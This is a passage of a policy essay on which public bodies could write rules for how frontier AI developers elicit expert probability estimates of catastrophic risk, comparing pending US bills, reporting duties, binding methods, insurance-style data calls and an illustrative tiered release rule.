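Premise 7 is that some body is fit to write the rules. That body would need authority over the companies, knowledge of both elicitation and AI, and access to evidence that the companies don't publish. No existing body is strong in all three, but writing a weak rule requires less of them than writing a strong one. For example, an agency can require companies to describe their own method without knowing which methods work, but it would need to know that before telling them how to run a panel.

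### The public bodies that could write them

The EU's AI Office has the most authority to write the rules. Its guidance already governs how signatories read the EU Code's safety chapter, so the office could act without new legislation. It has less experience with expert panels than EFSA, which has spent a decade training people to run them. But both are EU bodies, and the office could adapt EFSA's procedure and borrow its trainers.

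The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models and has already written a detailed protocol for drawing out their abilities. However, it is a research body without regulatory powers, so a company could ignore its guidance. It also relies on companies' cooperation to see models before release, which may make it hesitant to ask much of them.

Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes developers as already working with CAISI on tests before release, and argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. OpenAI has a stake in who regulates it, but the point is sound for elicitation, because an expert estimating how many groups want to make a biological weapon would do better with access to that intelligence.

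CAISI would also need enough staff. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a government check before release is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It added that with roughly five frontier labs to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

Standards bodies are used to writing procedures that companies can follow and auditors can check. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly. A standards body could probably agree on what companies should record sooner than on which elicitation protocol they should use.

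All these bodies would recruit from a small pool. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises on how to implement California's SB 53. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives developers' risk assessments, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. People who draft elicitation rules should therefore disclose their interests, as panel members should.

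### What the bills in Congress would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US federal proposals, pending in December 2026, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who does the testing and how binding the standards are.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Force |
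|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would include civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

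These laws might require judgments that tests alone can't settle. For example, under the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, licensed verifiers would have assessed whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Suppose the benefits are worth $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of the catastrophe is below 2%, so the verifier needs an estimate of that chance. The summary doesn't include a method for producing one.

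The July bill's deadlines would also have ruled out slow elicitations. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, which could be renewed on a new finding. An eight-month elicitation would take longer than both orders combined. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and a panel that reported within a few weeks could help with that.

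The regulator would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. The NRC took about five years to produce a usable general text on elicitation, so 180 days would be enough to adapt an existing procedure but not to develop a new one. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the bill for neglecting the office that would do this work. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues reasonably consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, but it would give the drafters time to test elicitation guidance on a few real releases.

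None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks. If Congress passed one of the current proposals, California could still require companies to disclose how they obtain their probabilities.

### From a reporting duty to a binding method

The least demanding rule would require companies to report how they obtained each risk estimate. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that SB 53 already requires developers to publish the results of catastrophic risk assessments before they release a model. California could also require them to disclose the exact question, the period it covers, who answered, each person's estimate, and how the company combined the estimates. The state wouldn't need to know which protocol is best or see a company's confidential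 tests. But a company could comply with a poor method, such as informally asking three managers, as long as it reported the method truthfully.

Developers could also publish their own elicitation protocols, since they know their models best and can revise a protocol quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, which could include these protocols. A company that commits to a protocol before consulting experts can't choose between the median and the mean after seeing their answers, but it can still choose a protocol that tends to give low estimates.

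That weakness is one reason to involve the government. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups argued that government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. ARI's August blueprint (2026) would let developers write their own frameworks but hold them to federal minimum standards. Elicitation could work the same way, with each company writing its own protocol and the regulator requiring a few basics, such as having experts write down private estimates before any discussion.

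Technical guidance from AISI, CAISI or a standards body would give companies a common text that the issuing body could update without a new law. If AISI and CAISI wrote it together, companies wouldn't have to reconcile two versions. Companies could still ignore the guidance unless a regulator or a law referred to it, which is how the earthquake committee's advice gained force.

A regulator can go further and announce that it will accept a particular method as sufficient, as the NRC does in its regulatory guides. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, so the AI Office could list several acceptable protocols and let companies justify others. It would need elicitation specialists to write the list and judge the alternatives.

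If an elicitation method were binding, companies would have to use it. The safety standards in the SAFE AI Act could in principle include such a method. This would make estimates easier to compare, but the regulator might choose a poor method, and regulations take longer to correct than guidance. A regulator has better grounds for binding rules on narrower points, such as requiring companies to keep each expert's estimates or forbidding them to average percentiles.

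Someone also has to check that companies comply. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, so the government must provide them at first. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can check whether a company followed a written protocol, even though they can't easily tell whether a 10% estimate is right.

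### Two developers report 1% and 10%

Suppose two developers each estimate the chance that someone uses its new model in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. One reports 1% and the other 10%, and neither explains how it got the number. The regulator requires stronger safeguards at 5% or higher.

The second model may be more dangerous, or the developers may have estimated risk over different periods. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years. The developers may even have received identical answers from their experts. If each asked five experts who said 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 8% and 40%, one could have reported the median, which is 1%, and the other the mean, which is 10%. A regulator who took both figures at face value would then require safeguards only from the company that reported the mean.

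Suppose this last explanation is correct, but the regulator doesn't know it. What the regulator could conclude depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the regulator receives | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% and 10% | Nothing about which model is riskier |
| Duty to report how each number was obtained | The question, the period, all ten answers and both formulas | The two panels gave the same answers |
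| Developers' own protocols | One protocol that specifies the median and one that specifies the mean | Neither company picked its formula after seeing the answers, but the figures aren't comparable |
| Technical guidance | Comparable figures if both companies follow it | The estimates match, unless a company ignored the guidance |
| Guidance accepted as sufficient | Figures from an accepted method, or a company's reasons for using another | The estimates match, or one company has to defend its choice |
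| Binding method | Two figures from the same formula | The estimates match, and both fall on the same side of 5% |

The reporting duty works well here because it covers each expert's answer. If the companies only had to describe their methods, the regulator would learn that one used the median and the other the mean, but couldn't convert either figure to match the other.

A binding method would treat the two companies equally, but the choice of formula would decide the outcome. If the law required the mean, both would report 10% and need stronger safeguards. If it required the median, both would report 1% and need none. The NRC faced the same choice with its pipe-break estimates and declined to pick one formula for every use. None of these rules would reveal an error that all the experts shared.

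### A climate panel for AI

Regulators could also get some of their estimates from a body with no power over companies. Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors assess published studies rather than do original research. They express their conclusions in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Defining the terms this way avoids the confusion Morgan found among EPA's advisers.

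An AI panel modelled on the IPCC could answer questions that every regulator faces, such as how many criminal groups would use a given capability if they had it, and companies and regulators could reuse its answers. But the IPCC takes years to complete an assessment, and it depends on published research, whereas much of the evidence on new AI models is confidential. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. An AI panel with the same procedure would let countries with large AI companies soften unwelcome findings.

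The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, already does part of this work. Ziosi and colleagues cite the 2026 edition as an attempt to map the existing consensus on AI risks and practices. Adding a few ranges elicited from experts to that report would be easier than founding a new panel.

### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, would ask insurers, following the model of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under that program, the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold after an extreme attack. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual "data call" to find out what such attacks would cost.

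The Treasury describes one fictional attack in detail. Insurers estimate the total losses, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers have had to take part, and at least 90% of those eligible respond. An outside firm collects the data and gives the Treasury anonymised totals.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the crash coordinates and assumptions about how quickly the cloud service returns. The Treasury Department gave insurers until 15 May to answer. Losses exceeded $240 billion in another modelled case, in which an attack on nuclear power plants released radioactive material.

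Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI disasters. It could estimate the damage well, because many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of loss. A hospital that loses its records faces similar costs whether or not the attackers used AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that writing scenarios is useful even if the loss estimates are noisy, because it makes people think about countermeasures.

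But a data call doesn't produce a probability. If insurers put the loss from an AI disaster at $240 billion, the expected yearly loss is $240 million if the chance is 0.1% a year and $2.4 billion if it is 1%. Insurers have no special knowledge of which probability is right, so someone would still have to ask security and AI experts.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because it gives less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful, since insurers in a data call assume the attack has happened and estimate the losses. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge the more basic difficulty that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others. Insurers' experience of single attacks would then be a poor guide to the total damage. The proposal is therefore most useful for estimating the damage in a bounded scenario,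 such as an attack on a cloud provider.

### Objections to setting a standard now

One objection is that it is too early for a standard. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting quickly or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can check. A duty to keep and report individual estimates fits that approach, because forecasts recorded in 2027 could be scored in 2029, providing the evidence needed to choose between methods. Guidance on method could expire after two years unless renewed.

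Formal rules might also make weak estimates look precise. A figure of 3.7% from a documented panel sounds more reliable than a manager's guess, even if the experts knew little more than the manager. Requiring ranges and letting experts decline to answer would reduce this risk but not remove it. But companies already publish or submit risk estimates, and an unexplained estimate of 1% looks as precise as a documented one.

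Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The top tier in the July FRONTIER Act covered developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A $2 million elicitation, the upper end of EPA's range, would be at most 0.02% of that. The delay matters more, because a company could lose far more than $2 million by postponing a release for several months. Both the expense and the delay would burden a small developer, which is a good reason to match the effort put into an elicitation to the importance of the decision.

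It is harder to stop a company from following the rules while defeating their purpose. The company could hold every required workshop and file every form, but invite only experts it knows will give low estimates. The paperwork could then make a bad estimate harder to challenge. Penalties for false statements wouldn't help, because every statement might be true.

The regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the panels for the most important decisions itself and repeating a random sample of the other elicitations with outside panels. Suppose it repeats 10 of 100 company elicitations, and the outside estimates are typically three times higher. It would then have grounds to distrust the other 90, but it would still need to find out which panels were closer to the truth.

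The last objection is that panels would take scarce experts away from testing models. Suppose five labs each release four major models a year, and each release needs eight experts for three days. That is 480 expert-days a year, or about two people working full time. If each expert needed 15 days per release, the total would be 2,400 days, or about ten people. Ten more specialists could do a lot of testing, so a rule that required a full elicitation for every release would probably do more harm than good.

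A regulator can avoid much of this burden by skipping panels where tests settle the decision and by asking questions common to several labs only once. For example, five labs could share one panel on how many criminals would attempt an attack. Many experts on criminals, hospitals or epidemics don't test AI models anyway.

Together, these replies support a binding duty to keep and report records, and guidance on method that companies may depart from if they explain why. Premise 7 holds for that combination in the EU, where the AI Office has the authority and could bring in outside experts. In the United States, it holds only if Congress gives CAISI or a new regulator enough power and staff. The case for a single binding method is much weaker, because no institution yet has the evidence to choose one.

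### An illustration of a tiered rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. It covers only whether a company may release a new model with its current cyber safeguards. The company needs stronger safeguards if there is at least a 5% chance that, within a year of release, someone uses the model in an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company tests the model first, and if it fails even the easy hacking tasks, no expert panel is needed.

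| | Quick | Standard | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company uses it | Test results are close to those of the last model a panel assessed | The model is clearly more capable, or the quick version didn't settle the decision | The standard version didn't settle the decision |
| Who answers | Three people, at least one from outside the company | Seven experts, at least five with no ties to the company | Ten to twelve experts chosen by the regulator |
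| Time | Two days | Three weeks | Four months |
| Method | Private written estimates of the fixed question | A shared evidence file that lists every test, ten seed questions, and private estimates before and after a discussion | The standard steps, plus separate estimates for each stage of an attack, three workshops, and independent reviewers throughout |
| Record | One page with each estimate and the reasons for it | All estimates and reasons, the seed results, the mean and the median | A public report, with a confidential annex for the regulator |
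| Result | Current safeguards are enough if every estimate is below 1% | The decision follows the mean and median if both are on the same side of 5% | The regulator decides and gives its reasons |

Suppose the quick panel says 0.5%, 0.8% and 3%. One estimate is above 1%, so the company has to run a standard elicitation. The seven experts say 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 9%. The median is 3% and the mean is about 3.9%, so the company may release the model with its current safeguards.

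If the last expert had said 24% instead of 9%, the median would still be 3% but the mean would be 6%. The company would then need a full elicitation, because the median and mean would fall on opposite sides of 5%. The developers who reported 1% and 10% would need one for the same reason. The company could release the model before the elicitation finished if it added the stronger safeguards, so a slow panel wouldn't force it to choose between a long delay and a less safe release.
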